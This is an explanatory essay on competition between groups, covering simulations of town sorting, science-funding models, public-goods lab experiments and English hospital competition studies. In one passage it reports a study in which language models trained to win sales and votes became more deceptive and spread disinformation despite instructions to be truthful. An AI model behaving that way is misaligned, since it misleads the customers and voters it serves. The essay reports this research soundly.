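A referendum on each question gives a town what its middle voter wants, which suits a fixed group of people well. But with referendums, every town settled on its policies within a few rounds and nobody wanted to move, even though many people lived among neighbours who wanted different things. Under party competition, policies kept changing in the early rounds and people moved much more.

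In the school example, when the city's families split three ways, as in the earlier voting example, any goal the ruling party picks can lose to another one. Policy therefore keeps changing, and families leave when they dislike the latest version. As they leave, the remaining families become more alike. Once more than half of them put exams first, no rival programme can win, and the policy stops changing.

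Kollman and colleagues explain the result by comparing it with annealing, in which a smith heats metal to loosen its atoms and then cools it slowly so that they settle into a better arrangement. Programmers use the same idea, called simulated annealing, to search for good solutions. A search that accepts only improvements stops at the first solution that no small change can improve. Accepting some changes for the worse may lead to a better solution, provided the search accepts fewer of them as time goes on. Party competition produces such setbacks automatically, since it is unstable in mixed towns and stable in uniform ones.

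The simulation measures only how happy people are at the end, so it counts no loss for a family that moved six times. The towns also have no fixed goals, because parties change their programmes to win votes. A founder who insisted on serving red chile would have separated the two chile towns at once, much as a determined founder might start the ski village.

Janssen (2019), in *Tiebout sorting*, rebuilt the model and reports that his version fits the original results "pretty well". Seagren (2015), in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*, also reproduced the results, then varied the assumptions about what voters want. The results for one town held up very well, but those for several towns were more sensitive to these changes. In an earlier draft, *A model-to-model analysis of Tiebout competition and local politics*, he also tried other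 voting rules and found little evidence that any of them left voters more satisfied. The advantage of referendums within a single town therefore looks solid. The reversal with several towns is a real property of the model, but a city should be cautious about choosing its voting system on that basis.

### When the richer part of a city leaves

Kollman and colleagues modeled citizens with different preferences and no incomes, whereas the 100 residents in Penn's (2004) *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation* have the same tastes and randomly drawn incomes. They live on a ten-by-ten grid that starts as one city. An income tax pays for shared services, and the median voter's preferences determine how much the city spends and how steeply the tax rises with income.

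The program then draws a random straight line across the city, and the residents vote on splitting along it. A split needs a majority of the whole city, and in half the runs it also needs 75% of the people on one side of the line. After a split, two people in different cities can swap homes if neither ends up worse off. The program keeps proposing splits until none can pass.

Penn ran the model 5,400 times. When cities had more freedom to set their tax rates, more of them formed, rich and poor lived further apart, and total welfare was lower. The 75% rule led to fewer splits and higher welfare. The splits benefited richer residents and hurt poorer ones.

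Under Penn's formula for welfare, a split that most residents vote for can lower total welfare. Suppose 60 residents earn 100 each and 40 earn 25, and everyone pays half their income in tax, the rate each of them would choose. This raises 3,500 for services. If the richer 60 outvote the other 40 and form their own city, they have 3,000 to spend on services they no longer share with the poorer residents, whose city has only 500. With a mild crowding effect (services are worth less to each person as more people use them), each richer resident is about 8% better off, each poorer one is about 50% worse off, and total welfare falls by about 7%.

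Further splits can leave more people worse off. If 35 of the richer 60 later leave the other 25 behind, up to 65 of the original 100 may be worse off than at the start, although a majority approved each step. Penn concluded that a wider choice of places to live can leave most people worse off in this way. She suggested giving decisions about city boundaries to somebody with an interest in the welfare of the whole area.

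The residents in Penn's model all want the same things, so separating cannot group them by shared goals. The model therefore measures the harm from sorting by income but leaves out the main benefit Tiebout had in mind. Real cities have both the harm and the benefit, and which is larger depends partly on the type of tax. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) fitted a model of many towns to realistic figures. When the towns relied on property taxes, a single central provider often did better, because poorer households moved into rich towns and paid little tax by living in small houses. Separate towns could be efficient if they charged everyone the same amount, but poorer households would find that tax the hardest to pay.

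### Citizens who pay for their ideals

In *The economics of utopia*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and colleagues simulated competition between five ideals, which they call utopias: the free market, state ownership, civil liberties, group identity (such as nation or religion) and nature. Each citizen supports one ideal and gives 10%, 20% or 30% of their resources, including time, to promoting it. An ideal gains followers when its supporters give more on average than society as a whole does.

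Supporters also copy whichever level of giving seems to bring more satisfaction. Giving is satisfying in itself, and more so when the ideal is popular. People like companions who are slightly more generous than they are and resent those who are slightly less generous.

To represent the United States in the 1960s, the researchers assigned 30% of the starting population to civil liberties, 25% to the market, 20% to group identity, 15% to the state and 10% to nature. The market's supporters were the least generous, giving 18% of their resources on average, compared with 20.5% for supporters of civil liberties. Yet the market ended up with more than 99.9% of the population.

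Free markets won because only 10% of their supporters were middling givers, so the most devoted had few people to resent. They stayed satisfied, and others copied them. Among supporters of civil liberties, 35% were middling givers, which made the most devoted unhappy, and many of them gave less. That ideal kept losing activists until mostly half-hearted supporters were left. The merits of the ideals played no part in the result, so the model is informative about how movements keep their activists but gives no reason to think that free markets are the better ideal.

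Almudi and colleagues checked how much the outcome depended on their settings, some of which they call somewhat arbitrary. The market still won when it started with anywhere from 9% to 65% of the population, and with every set of giving levels they tried. But the outcome changed with the weight that citizens give to their fellow supporters' behaviour. They had set this weight at 0.5, and at 0.18 or below civil liberties won instead.

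In another scenario, all five ideals started equal in size and nearly equal in devotion. All five survived when the weight was 0.02, and two survived at 0.05. Only nature survived at 0.07, and only the market at 0.1. Nobody has measured this weight in real people, so the model can't predict which ideal will win. Its match with American history is weak evidence, since the researchers knew that history when they built the model.

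In this model, two ideals can coexist permanently only if their supporters give equally on average. Otherwise, the movement whose supporters give more grows until it is the only one left. A population that wants to keep several goals may therefore need a common rule, such as a cap on political spending, that limits how much a movement gains from its members' zeal.

### Dividing up the work of science

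Philosophers of science have asked the narrower question of how many people should work on an idea that is probably wrong. Philip Kitcher began *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured it in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If all chemists had always worked on whichever theory looked better at the time, nobody would have developed the alternative.

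Suppose 100 chemists can choose between a leading theory and a rival, and at most one of them is right. If n chemists work on the leading theory, the chance that they establish it is 0.6 × n/(n + 20). If m chemists work on the rival, the chance that they establish it is 0.3 × m/(m + 20). If all 100 work on the leading theory, the community has a 50% chance of finding the right theory. The best division is 62 on the leading theory and 38 on the rival, which raises the chance to 65%.

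Chemists who each want to back the theory most likely to be true will all work on the leading one. If they instead want a prize that the winning side shares equally, some will switch to the rival theory, where they would share it with fewer people. They stop switching when the expected prize is the same on both sides, with about 73 chemists on the leading theory and 27 on the rival. The chance of success is then 64%, nearly the best possible. Kitcher used this example to argue that scientists with impure motives may serve the truth better than scientists who care only about the truth.

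A gap between the goal and the success criterion did harm in earlier examples, such as schools that compete for enrolment, but here it helps, because a shared prize spreads the chemists across different theories. This works only if the prize goes to the theory that proves right. If it went to the most popular theory, the chemists would crowd onto the same one again.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates a field of research as a landscape. Each point is a way of studying the subject, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The scientists don't know in advance where the hills are. Some ignore what others have done, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Followers did worse than scientists who ignored others' work, and mavericks did far better than both.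 In mixed groups, mavericks also made followers more productive.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the model and concluded that it had not shown any benefit from dividing the work. They also showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that if mavericks are always better, the model implies that everybody should be one, so it gives no reason to divide the work. She attributed this to the model's implausible assumptions. In her own model, a mixture of people who explore new areas and people who work through promising ones did better, provided that scientists could change topics fairly easily and knew something about work unlike their own.

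So the milder claim for a mixture held up, subject to Thoma's condition, but the strong claim for mavericks did not. The condition also matters for competing groups. If the networks in the city never hear about each other's schools, or are too rigid to change, nobody will follow up what the adventurous networks discover.

Because all these scientists share one goal, the models leave open whether groups with different goals would learn from each other as readily.

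### How long disagreement should last

The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that a community can settle on a worse theory by agreeing too quickly. In his simulations, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Zollman's argument to AI systems that answer questions together.

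Suppose the old treatment for an illness works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. If one laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 17% chance that it cures four or fewer and looks worse than the old one. If every laboratory hears of this result and gives up on the new treatment, nobody collects any more data, and the mistake can last for decades. If five laboratories each run the trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five see four or fewer cures is about one in 8,000. Those with good results can then persuade the rest.

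Zollman found that communities with fewer links between scientists took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubborn scientists had a similar effect, since they kept testing an idea after others had dropped it. But a community with both few links and stubborn members could stay divided long after the evidence was clear. He therefore argues for temporary diversity, which lasts long enough for people to test the rival ideas properly and then gives way to agreement.

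In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor narrowed this result, finding that fewer links between scientists help only when the problem is hard, for example when there are few scientists, the trials are small and the two methods are almost equally good. On easier problems, sharing everything is faster and just as reliable. Competing schools or communities probably face hard problems, because they are few, their results take years to appear, and luck affects them all.

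Simulations from 2026 examine more closely what people should share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) returns to phlogiston. In its model, a scientist can hold both the phlogiston and oxygen theories at once, with separate predictions and a separate level of support for each. Both theories predict that burning takes up gas, but the oxygen theory correctly predicts that the burnt solid gains weight, while the phlogiston theory predicts that it loses weight. Eight scientists measure the gas and eight measure the weight.

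When the scientists shared only their predictions under each theory, the group measuring weight came to favour oxygen and the group measuring gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. In another run, the evidence changed partway through. Scientists who held two theories went through a period of uncertainty and then switched theories, while those with a single model only adjusted their estimates.

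This shows that a group with little evidence of its own can benefit from hearing what better-informed groups believe. But the group measuring weight happened to be right. If its instruments had been faulty, the same sharing would have spread the error, which is Zollman's worry. It would be sensible to let groups test their ideas separately for a while before they share both results and conclusions.

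Temporary disagreement also has to be real to help. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested groups of AI language models. Some groups had to keep debating, while others heard dissent only for a time. With GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, temporary dissent helped and permanent debate did harm, as Zollman's argument predicts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only when the models revised their views, rather than just giving more varied answers. A city would likewise learn little from three school networks with different slogans and the same lessons.

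A centre that collects everyone's lessons can also narrow what people try. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), 100 firms look for good combinations of decisions, where the value of each decision depends on several others. A shared body of knowledge passes on whatever choices recur among as many as ten leading combinations, but these common choices are not always what made the combinations successful. This mismatch appeared in problems of different sizes and complexity, though it might shrink or vanish if the firms searched differently. Mill's "central depository" would have the same weakness if it recommended whatever most successful schools did. It could guard against this by testing whether a practice works before recommending it and keeping a record of what unusual schools have learned.

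## Laboratory experiments in which people choose between groups

Experimental economists observe how people react to one another when real money is at stake, whereas in a simulation the programmer decides how they react.

### A group that could punish and one that could not

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk ran with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach and published in *Science* in 2006. It had 84 participants and lasted 30 rounds. In each round, each person chose one of two groups, received 20 units of money, and put as much of it as they liked into the group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the members, whatever each had put in.

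In a group of eight, someone who puts in 1 unit gets 0.2 back, and the other seven gain 1.4 between them. Each member therefore earns most by putting in nothing. But members end up with 20 units each if they all put in nothing, and 32 each if they all put in everything.

Everybody received another 20 units each round. In one group, people kept them. In the other, members saw what everyone had put in and could then spend these units on rewards or punishments. A unit of reward gave the recipient 1, and a unit of punishment took away 3. Punishment can make free riding unprofitable. If seven of eight members put in everything and the eighth puts in nothing, she earns 16 more than she would by putting in everything too, but she loses 21 if each of the others spends 1 unit on punishing her.

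In the first round, only 36.9% of people chose the group with rewards and punishments. They contributed more than the others (12.7 units against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4) because they punished one another heavily. Free riders in the group without punishment earned the most, 49.7, and more people joined that group in the second round.

After that, contributions in the group without punishment fell towards zero. Members of the punishing group learned to contribute nearly everything, so they seldom had to punish anyone. From the fifth round on, generous members of the punishing group earned more than free riders in the group without punishment. By the last round, 92.9% of people had chosen the punishing group and were contributing an average of 19.4 units out of 20. The few people left in the group without punishment contributed nothing.

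Nearly everybody came to prefer the group that paid less in the first round. It survived because the experimenters did not close it after that round, and because some of its founders were not simply choosing what paid best. In the first round, 11 of the 84 people both contributed at least 15 units and spent their own money on punishing others. Newcomers soon did the same, and 63% of them punished somebody as soon as they arrived.

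A new network of schools could easily start similarly. If it spends its first two years enforcing rules against bullying, it may lose pupils to schools that ignore the problem. The city could guarantee funding to every new network for a few years, but this would also keep bad networks open. In the experiment, four rounds of protection would have been enough, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

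In a later experiment, Gürerk told new participants how an earlier session had gone. They were less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on punishment. Publishing the results of one trial can therefore reduce the next population's early losses.

In another version, one group offered only rewards. Its members contributed a fair amount at first but little later, while a group with only punishments did as well as one with both. Members mostly rewarded people who were already contributing, and had to keep doing so, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing while everybody cooperates. Nearly all team leaders who could choose either method started with rewards, but most ended up choosing punishment.

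Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with seven AI language model agents over 15 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 98% of the time and contributed an average of 13.7 units out of 20. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, about as much as people in Gürerk's punishing group. However, these two models hardly ever punished, while people had used about five units of punishment for every three of reward. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and free-rode in 69% of its decisions. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, chose that group every time at one setting. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

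### People who want different things

Gürerk's groups had different rules, but the experimenters paid everybody by the same formula. To study people with different wants, the economist Andrea Robbett paid them by different formulas. For *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting* (2014), she ran 17 sessions of 20 rounds, with eight people in each. In every round they chose among six locations and paid towards a public good that only people in that location could enjoy. Her dissertation, *Experiments on the Dynamics of Community Formation* (2011), gives the formula. Someone who pays x, in a location where the members together pay X, earns

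A × ln X − x.

A was 85 for four of the eight people and 5 for the other four. If everyone in a location pays the same amount, each person does best when that amount equals their A. No single payment would make both kinds better off together than apart.

In some sessions, people could pay whatever they liked. Those who valued the good most kept leaving locations where others paid little and moving to empty ones. The others followed, and contributions fell again. On average, people earned less than theory predicts they would have if they had all stayed in one place. In an earlier set of experiments, Robbett charged a fee to enter any location, and some locations had a fee three times as high as the others. When the good could become crowded, people who valued it highly made 85% of the moves into the expensive locations, where contributions were more than twice as high. But these communities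 broke up just as quickly as the rest. This casts doubt on the idea that generous people can protect themselves by grouping together, because others have a reason to follow them.

In other sessions, each location had a fixed tax, or a fixed total that its members shared equally. People quickly sorted themselves by how much of the good they wanted. In the last five rounds, those who wanted a lot and those who wanted little were in separate locations about 94% of the time. But they often ended up in locations with the wrong tax, and gained only about half as much as they would have from the best stable arrangement.

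For example, suppose four people with A = 85 have gathered in a location where the tax is 30. Each earns about 377, but all four would earn about 410 in a location where the tax is 85. Someone who moves there alone earns only 293, and two who move together earn 352 each. A person therefore gains by moving only if at least two of the others move with her, and Robbett's participants could not talk to each other. Stiglitz's skiers on the beach island were stuck for the same reason.

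In the remaining sessions, the members of each location voted on the tax every round, and the median vote became the tax. People took about six rounds to sort themselves, compared with two and a half when taxes were fixed. But once they had gathered in a location, they could vote for the tax they wanted without anyone moving. By the end, 92.5% of people were voting for their ideal tax, and earnings came close to those in the best stable arrangement.

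Voting did badly in the simulation by Kollman and colleagues, where towns that held referendums settled down before people had sorted themselves. But that simulation compared referendums with party competition, whereas Robbett compared voting with fixed policies. Her participants also voted on a single question and differed greatly in what they wanted, which gave them a strong reason to separate.

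Sorting did not benefit everyone. If all eight people lived together and paid whatever they liked, in theory those with A = 85 would pay for all of the good, and those with A = 5 would earn about 22 each. In the best stable arrangement, those with A = 5 live apart from those with A = 85, pay for their own small amount of the good, and earn about 10 each. As in Penn's simulated city, the people who gain most from separating are the ones who had been paying for others.

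### Splitting up too much

People may also separate when they would do better together. In *Voting with hands and feet* (2014), Robbett gave eight people ideal policies between 0 and 1, with two people at each of 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85. Each person earned the number of people in her group minus 60 times the squared distance between the group's policy and her ideal. Larger groups therefore paid more for a given distance, but a group whose members had different ideals could not choose a policy that was ideal for all of them.

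| Arrangement | Earnings with an ideal of 0.15 or 0.85 | Earnings with an ideal of 0.35 or 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, each with its ideal policy | 2 | 2 |
| Two groups of four, with policies of 0.25 and 0.75 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| One group of eight, with a policy of 0.5 | 0.65 | 6.65 |

Total earnings are highest when all eight people form one group, but the people at the extremes would leave it. The best stable arrangement is the two groups of four. When each location had a fixed policy, people never reached this arrangement, although locations with the compromise policies were available, and nearly everyone ended up in a pair. When group members could vote, most people reached the two groups of four. Average earnings were still less than halfway from those of the worst stable arrangement to those of the best, partly because some sessions did not reach the two groups of four.

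The difference comes from what happens after somebody makes an unprofitable move. Suppose one of the two people with an ideal of 0.15 joins the pair at 0.35. She then earns 0.6 instead of 2, and the partner she left earns 1. If he follows her and the policy is fixed at 0.35, each of the two earns 1.6, so they would do better as a pair again. If the four of them can vote, the policy moves to 0.25 and everybody earns 3.4. Her unprofitable move has then led them all to a better arrangement, much as a move on a whim did in the two chile towns.

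A city with many specialised school networks could have the same problem. Some families who prefer exam schools and some who prefer trades schools might be happy to share a larger school that taught both and had better laboratories and more sport. If no network changes its mission, such a school will appear only if somebody founds it and enough families join at once. Robbett's result is therefore a reason to let members influence a group's goals as well as choose between groups. The drawback is that groups that keep adjusting to their members may become more alike.

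### Changing the rules at home

People often have reasons to stay where they are, such as family and friends. In *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia built such an attachment into an experiment like Gürerk's. They ran 50 sessions, each with ten people who started in two groups of five. People got a better return from the common pot in the group where they had started.

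Group A had no penalties. In Group B, everyone paid a fee of 15 units a round, and the experimenters took 80% of whatever people kept for themselves. If all members of Group B contributed their full 50 units, those who started there earned 97.5 each and those who had moved from Group A earned 80. If nobody in Group A contributed, its members earned 50. Someone in Group A would therefore gain by moving, but would gain more if Group A adopted the penalties.

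In half the sessions, people could only move between groups. Group A shrank from five members to about two, and its members earned 67 units a round on average, against 82 in Group B. In the other half, each group could also vote every five rounds on whether to have penalties. Group A kept more than four members on average, and the gap in earnings between the groups was 4 units instead of 15. Average earnings over both groups were 84.07, compared with 78.47 when people could only move. People also moved less often, and some who had left returned to their old group in time to vote.

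Voting helped because people could adopt a good rule in their own group instead of moving to a group that had it. In plural competition, this is copying, and in Hirschman's terms, voice made exit less necessary. Cobo-Reyes and colleagues also point to a later study by Gürerk and colleagues, in which cooperation lasted partly because people had chosen their community. Penalties that an authority imposed on everybody might therefore have worked less well.

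Free movement also changes which rules people vote for. In *Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues had groups vote between letting members punish one another and paying a small fee for automatic fines. Some groups were closed, and others let people come and go. In groups that had cooperated well from the start, 84% of people in closed groups voted for punishing one another, compared with 54% in open ones. In groups that had started badly, 33% did so in closed groups and 46% in open ones. Cooperative groups trusted their informal habits less when people could move, presumably because newcomers might not share them.

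Movement also made the groups more alike. Votes after good and bad starts differed by 51 percentage points in closed groups but only 8 points in open ones. The variety that competition needs may therefore depend on limiting how quickly people can join. A religious community can do this without stopping anybody from leaving, for example by asking newcomers to wait a year before they become full members.

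### Rivals that fight over a prize

Punishing free riders helped Gürerk's participants because money in the common pot grew by 60%. In some contests, effort produces nothing and only takes the prize from somebody else. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) studied such a case in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, using a Tullock contest, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

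In each of 20 rounds, two sides competed for a prize worth 1,000 points to every member of the winning side. A side was either one person or a team of four, whose members decided separately how much to spend. In theory, each side should spend a total of 250 points, whatever its size. When one team member spends more, the team is more likely to win, so the others have less reason to spend.

In a 2007 version of the paper, Abbink and colleagues reported that teams spent more than four times the predicted amount, and about twice as much as people competing alone. They spent just as much when their opponent was a single person. By the end of the experiment, the teams' losses had fallen to 2.6 times the prediction.

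Teams whose members could punish each other spent more than twice as much in the final rounds as teams whose members could not. The two competing teams' spending equaled more than three-quarters of the prize's value. With the cost of the punishments included, losses reached about 4,350 points, or 869% of the prediction, and the prize was worth 4,000 points to the winning team.

The same tool therefore made one population rich and another poor. Groups get more out of their members when they are better organised, which makes a common cap on wasteful spending, such as advertising by school networks, more important.

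These participants were students with no cause to fight for, in teams the experimenters had put together. People who believe the other side is wicked might spend even more. But they would be spending their own savings, not points the experimenters had just given them.

### Keeping groups partly apart

In Zollman's simulations, scientists with fewer links were slower to agree but more often right. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found a similar effect among real people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time.

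Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B. A good enough combination on either line gave the student a new ingredient, which made better combinations possible. After three discoveries on one line, nobody could get further without also having made three on the other.

In half the groups, everyone saw after every attempt what all the others had made. When one student found something good, the rest usually copied it within two attempts. These groups did better at first, but they all got stuck following one line, and none completed both. In the other groups, students worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results, except that people occasionally visited another pair in the second half of the experiment. These groups were slower at first, but seven of the 12 completed both lines, and all seven then combined them.

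In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same line. If each pair is equally likely to take either line, this will happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. With five pairs, it would happen only one time in 16. As in the example of five groups choosing goals, separate attempts help only if they differ. The other two groups that failed started on different lines but dropped one after a visit showed that the other was doing better.

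Keeping people apart does not suit every problem. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, well-connected groups did better at searching a map for the best spot. Derex and Boyd explain the difference by noting that people could jump to any spot on that map at any time, whereas each discovery in their own experiment depended on earlier ones. They also warn that small, isolated communities can lose skills, which could not happen in their experiment because nobody forgot anything.

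Real school networks are probably more like the remedies task than the map task, because a new way of teaching bricklaying takes years to develop and builds on earlier steps. A city might therefore let its networks develop separately for a few years, then have teachers spend a term in each other's schools. But Derex and Boyd's students all wanted a better remedy, whereas the networks have different goals. A character school that sees an exam school's results may copy its goal along with its method.

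### Popularity and merit

People choosing between competing groups often look at what others have chosen. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how well popularity follows quality when people do this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song.

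The worlds started out identical, but different songs became hits in each. One song that ranked 26th when people chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. When the website listed the songs in order of popularity, the hits became more popular and harder to predict.

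Someone who had seen only one world might have concluded that its top song won on merit. Similarly, if only one city has tried competing school networks, the largest network may be ahead because a few popular families joined it early. The city could reduce this effect by asking parents to visit schools and list their preferences before it publishes enrolment figures. Families would then lose some useful information, since a school that everybody avoids may have a real problem.

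People who compete for an audience can also learn to please it in harmful ways. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated customers and voters. Training that raised a model's sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14%, and training that raised its vote share by 4.9% raised disinformation by 22.3%, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Neither the competitors nor the audiences were human, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. But the result fits Braganza's model, in which fierce competition favours whatever raises the score.

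### Wants that the experimenter supplies

In most of these experiments, the experimenter assigns participants their goals. In Robbett's sessions, for example, participants could look up in a table what each choice would earn them. They could not discover or be persuaded that they had been wrong about what was worth having, so such experiments cannot test whether competition leads people to better goals.

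Paying people by a formula also makes the goal and its metric the same. Gürerk's participants knew after every round exactly how much each group had earned, while parents choosing the character network would have to wait years for a result. The better group in the experiment took five rounds to pull ahead. If each round lasted as long as a child's time at school, that would take decades, and many families would have left by then.

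The stakes and the cost of moving were also low. Cobo-Reyes and colleagues paid people about £14 on average for 30 rounds. Robbett charged people 5 units to move when those who valued the public good highly could earn around 400 in a round. A family that has to sell its house, or leave a church where it has friends, would move much less readily, so people would sort themselves into real communities more slowly and a bad group could last longer. Most participants were students, who may not be typical. In one of Robbett's earlier experiments, a sample that included non-students responded less to changes in the return on contributions than students at Harvard and Caltech did.

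Some people brought values of their own into the laboratory. The 11 founders of Gürerk's punishing group punished free riders although it lowered their own earnings. Robbett's participants sometimes left people who contributed little, even when leaving cost them money. These values affected which groups succeeded, although the experiments' payoff formulas did not reward them. A stronger test would start with convictions that people already hold. For example, groups could raise money for causes their members had chosen and compete for new members over a year. Researchers could then see whether newcomers came to care about the cause or only liked the company, and whether the groups that grew had done the most for their cause.

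## Field studies of hospitals, schools and research funders

Competition between real hospitals or schools has much higher stakes than a laboratory experiment, because patients may die and children may spend years in a poor classroom. In most of the cases economists have studied, the government pays, and an organisation earns more by attracting more users. These cases test plural competition only if the rivals have different goals. English hospitals all worked to the same official measures, but schools differ more in their goals, and two American research funders judge scientists in very different ways.

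### English hospitals that competed on price

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge and is funded by taxes. Until 1991 local health authorities ran their own hospitals. The Conservative government then made the hospitals independent and required them to compete for contracts from the authorities. The two sides bargained over price and the number of patients, and waiting time was usually the only aspect of quality they negotiated.

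In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared hospitals that had many nearby rivals with those that had few, as government policy on competition changed. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The researchers measured quality by the death rate among heart-attack patients. Ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so a good hospital's death rate is not pushed up by the sickest patients choosing it.

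Hospitals with more competition had shorter waiting times and higher death rates. In a 2003 version of the paper, Propper and colleagues reported that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the harm more than cancelled out the gains from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare (2008), a trade publication, put at 7%.

The researchers concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured quality to improve waiting times, which everybody could see. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000) report in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* that hospital death rates were not public in any form until 1999. Suppose a hospital moves two nurses from its heart ward to its operating theatres. Its waiting list gets shorter, but one more heart patient dies each year. The health authority sees only the waiting list and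 gives the hospital the contract, so a rival has a reason to move two nurses as well. Braganza's score-chasers lasted longer than their colleagues for much the same reason.

The main doubt is whether heart attack care reflects the quality of the whole hospital. A health authority could take its hip operations elsewhere but not its emergencies, so hospitals may have neglected emergencies while improving the services that authorities could move. Propper and colleagues accept that overall quality could have risen.

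### The same hospitals at fixed prices

A Labour government ended this competition in 1997 and introduced a different kind in 2006. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of four or five hospitals for planned treatment. A new booking system showed each hospital's distance and waiting time, and a public website later added figures on deaths and infections. The government also set the price of each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper.

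*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Every hospital faced the new rules at once, but the rules mattered less to a hospital with no rival nearby. The researchers therefore looked at whether death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from. They measured choice with an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' shares of patients. The index is 1 for a single hospital, 0.5 for two equal ones and 0.33 for three.

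After the reform, a hospital in a market that was 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate about 2.5% lower, or a third of a percentage point, since about 13% of these patients died. By this estimate, a patient's risk would be about 1.25 points lower with three equal hospitals in the area than with two. Patients in less concentrated markets also went home slightly sooner, and spending did not rise. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

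The benefit was modest because concentration fell by only about 3% in those four years. Gaynor and colleagues put the immediate gain at some 3,350 years of life, worth £227 million, or about 0.2% of the NHS's annual budget. The final version of their paper, published in 2013, found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

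### Why the two reforms might have had opposite effects

Propper, in *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, gives two reasons: buyers no longer had to weigh quality against price, and they had more information. Patients themselves made limited use of the figures. Only about half remembered being offered a choice, but their doctors could steer them away from a poor hospital. Admissions grew faster at hospitals that had low death rates before the reform.

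When patients can choose their hospital, a fixed price per operation can raise or lower the quality of care. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs a hospital £4,600. Each extra patient brings in a surplus of £400, so if better care attracts patients, the hospital can spend up to £400 more on each of them to improve it. Another hospital, whose staff care a great deal about their patients, already spends £5,300 on each operation. It loses £300 on every patient it attracts, so patient choice gives it a reason to make its care a little worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, mention this possibility as one reason why economic theory gives no clear prediction. The possibility matters for groups with strong convictions, because a price that rewards ordinary providers for improving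 can leave the most devoted ones at a loss.

The explanation based on information and prices is plausible, but two reforms are too few to prove it. The 2006 reform also gave well-run hospitals more freedom over their money and brought in private clinics. Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, says nobody can yet tell how much each part of the reform contributed.

### The critics' case

The studies of the 2006 reform became a political issue when the government cited one, by Zack Cooper and colleagues, to support a bill extending competition. In *Bad science concerning NHS competition*, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) objected that people having a heart attack do not choose their hospital, and that no biological mechanism could explain how letting patients choose a hospital for knee operations would save people having heart attacks. Few patients had used the published figures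 to choose a hospital. Hospitals had also changed how they recorded diagnoses once their income depended on it. Pollock and colleagues thought the researchers had presented a statistical association as a cause.

*A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*, by Bloom, Cooper and colleagues, answers an earlier version of this criticism. The researchers use heart attacks as a sign of how well the whole hospital is run, and a hospital may improve simply because it could lose patients. They had also allowed for the spread of a new heart treatment. They pointed out that their critics had not objected to the study of the 1990s, which used similar data and methods and found that competition did harm.

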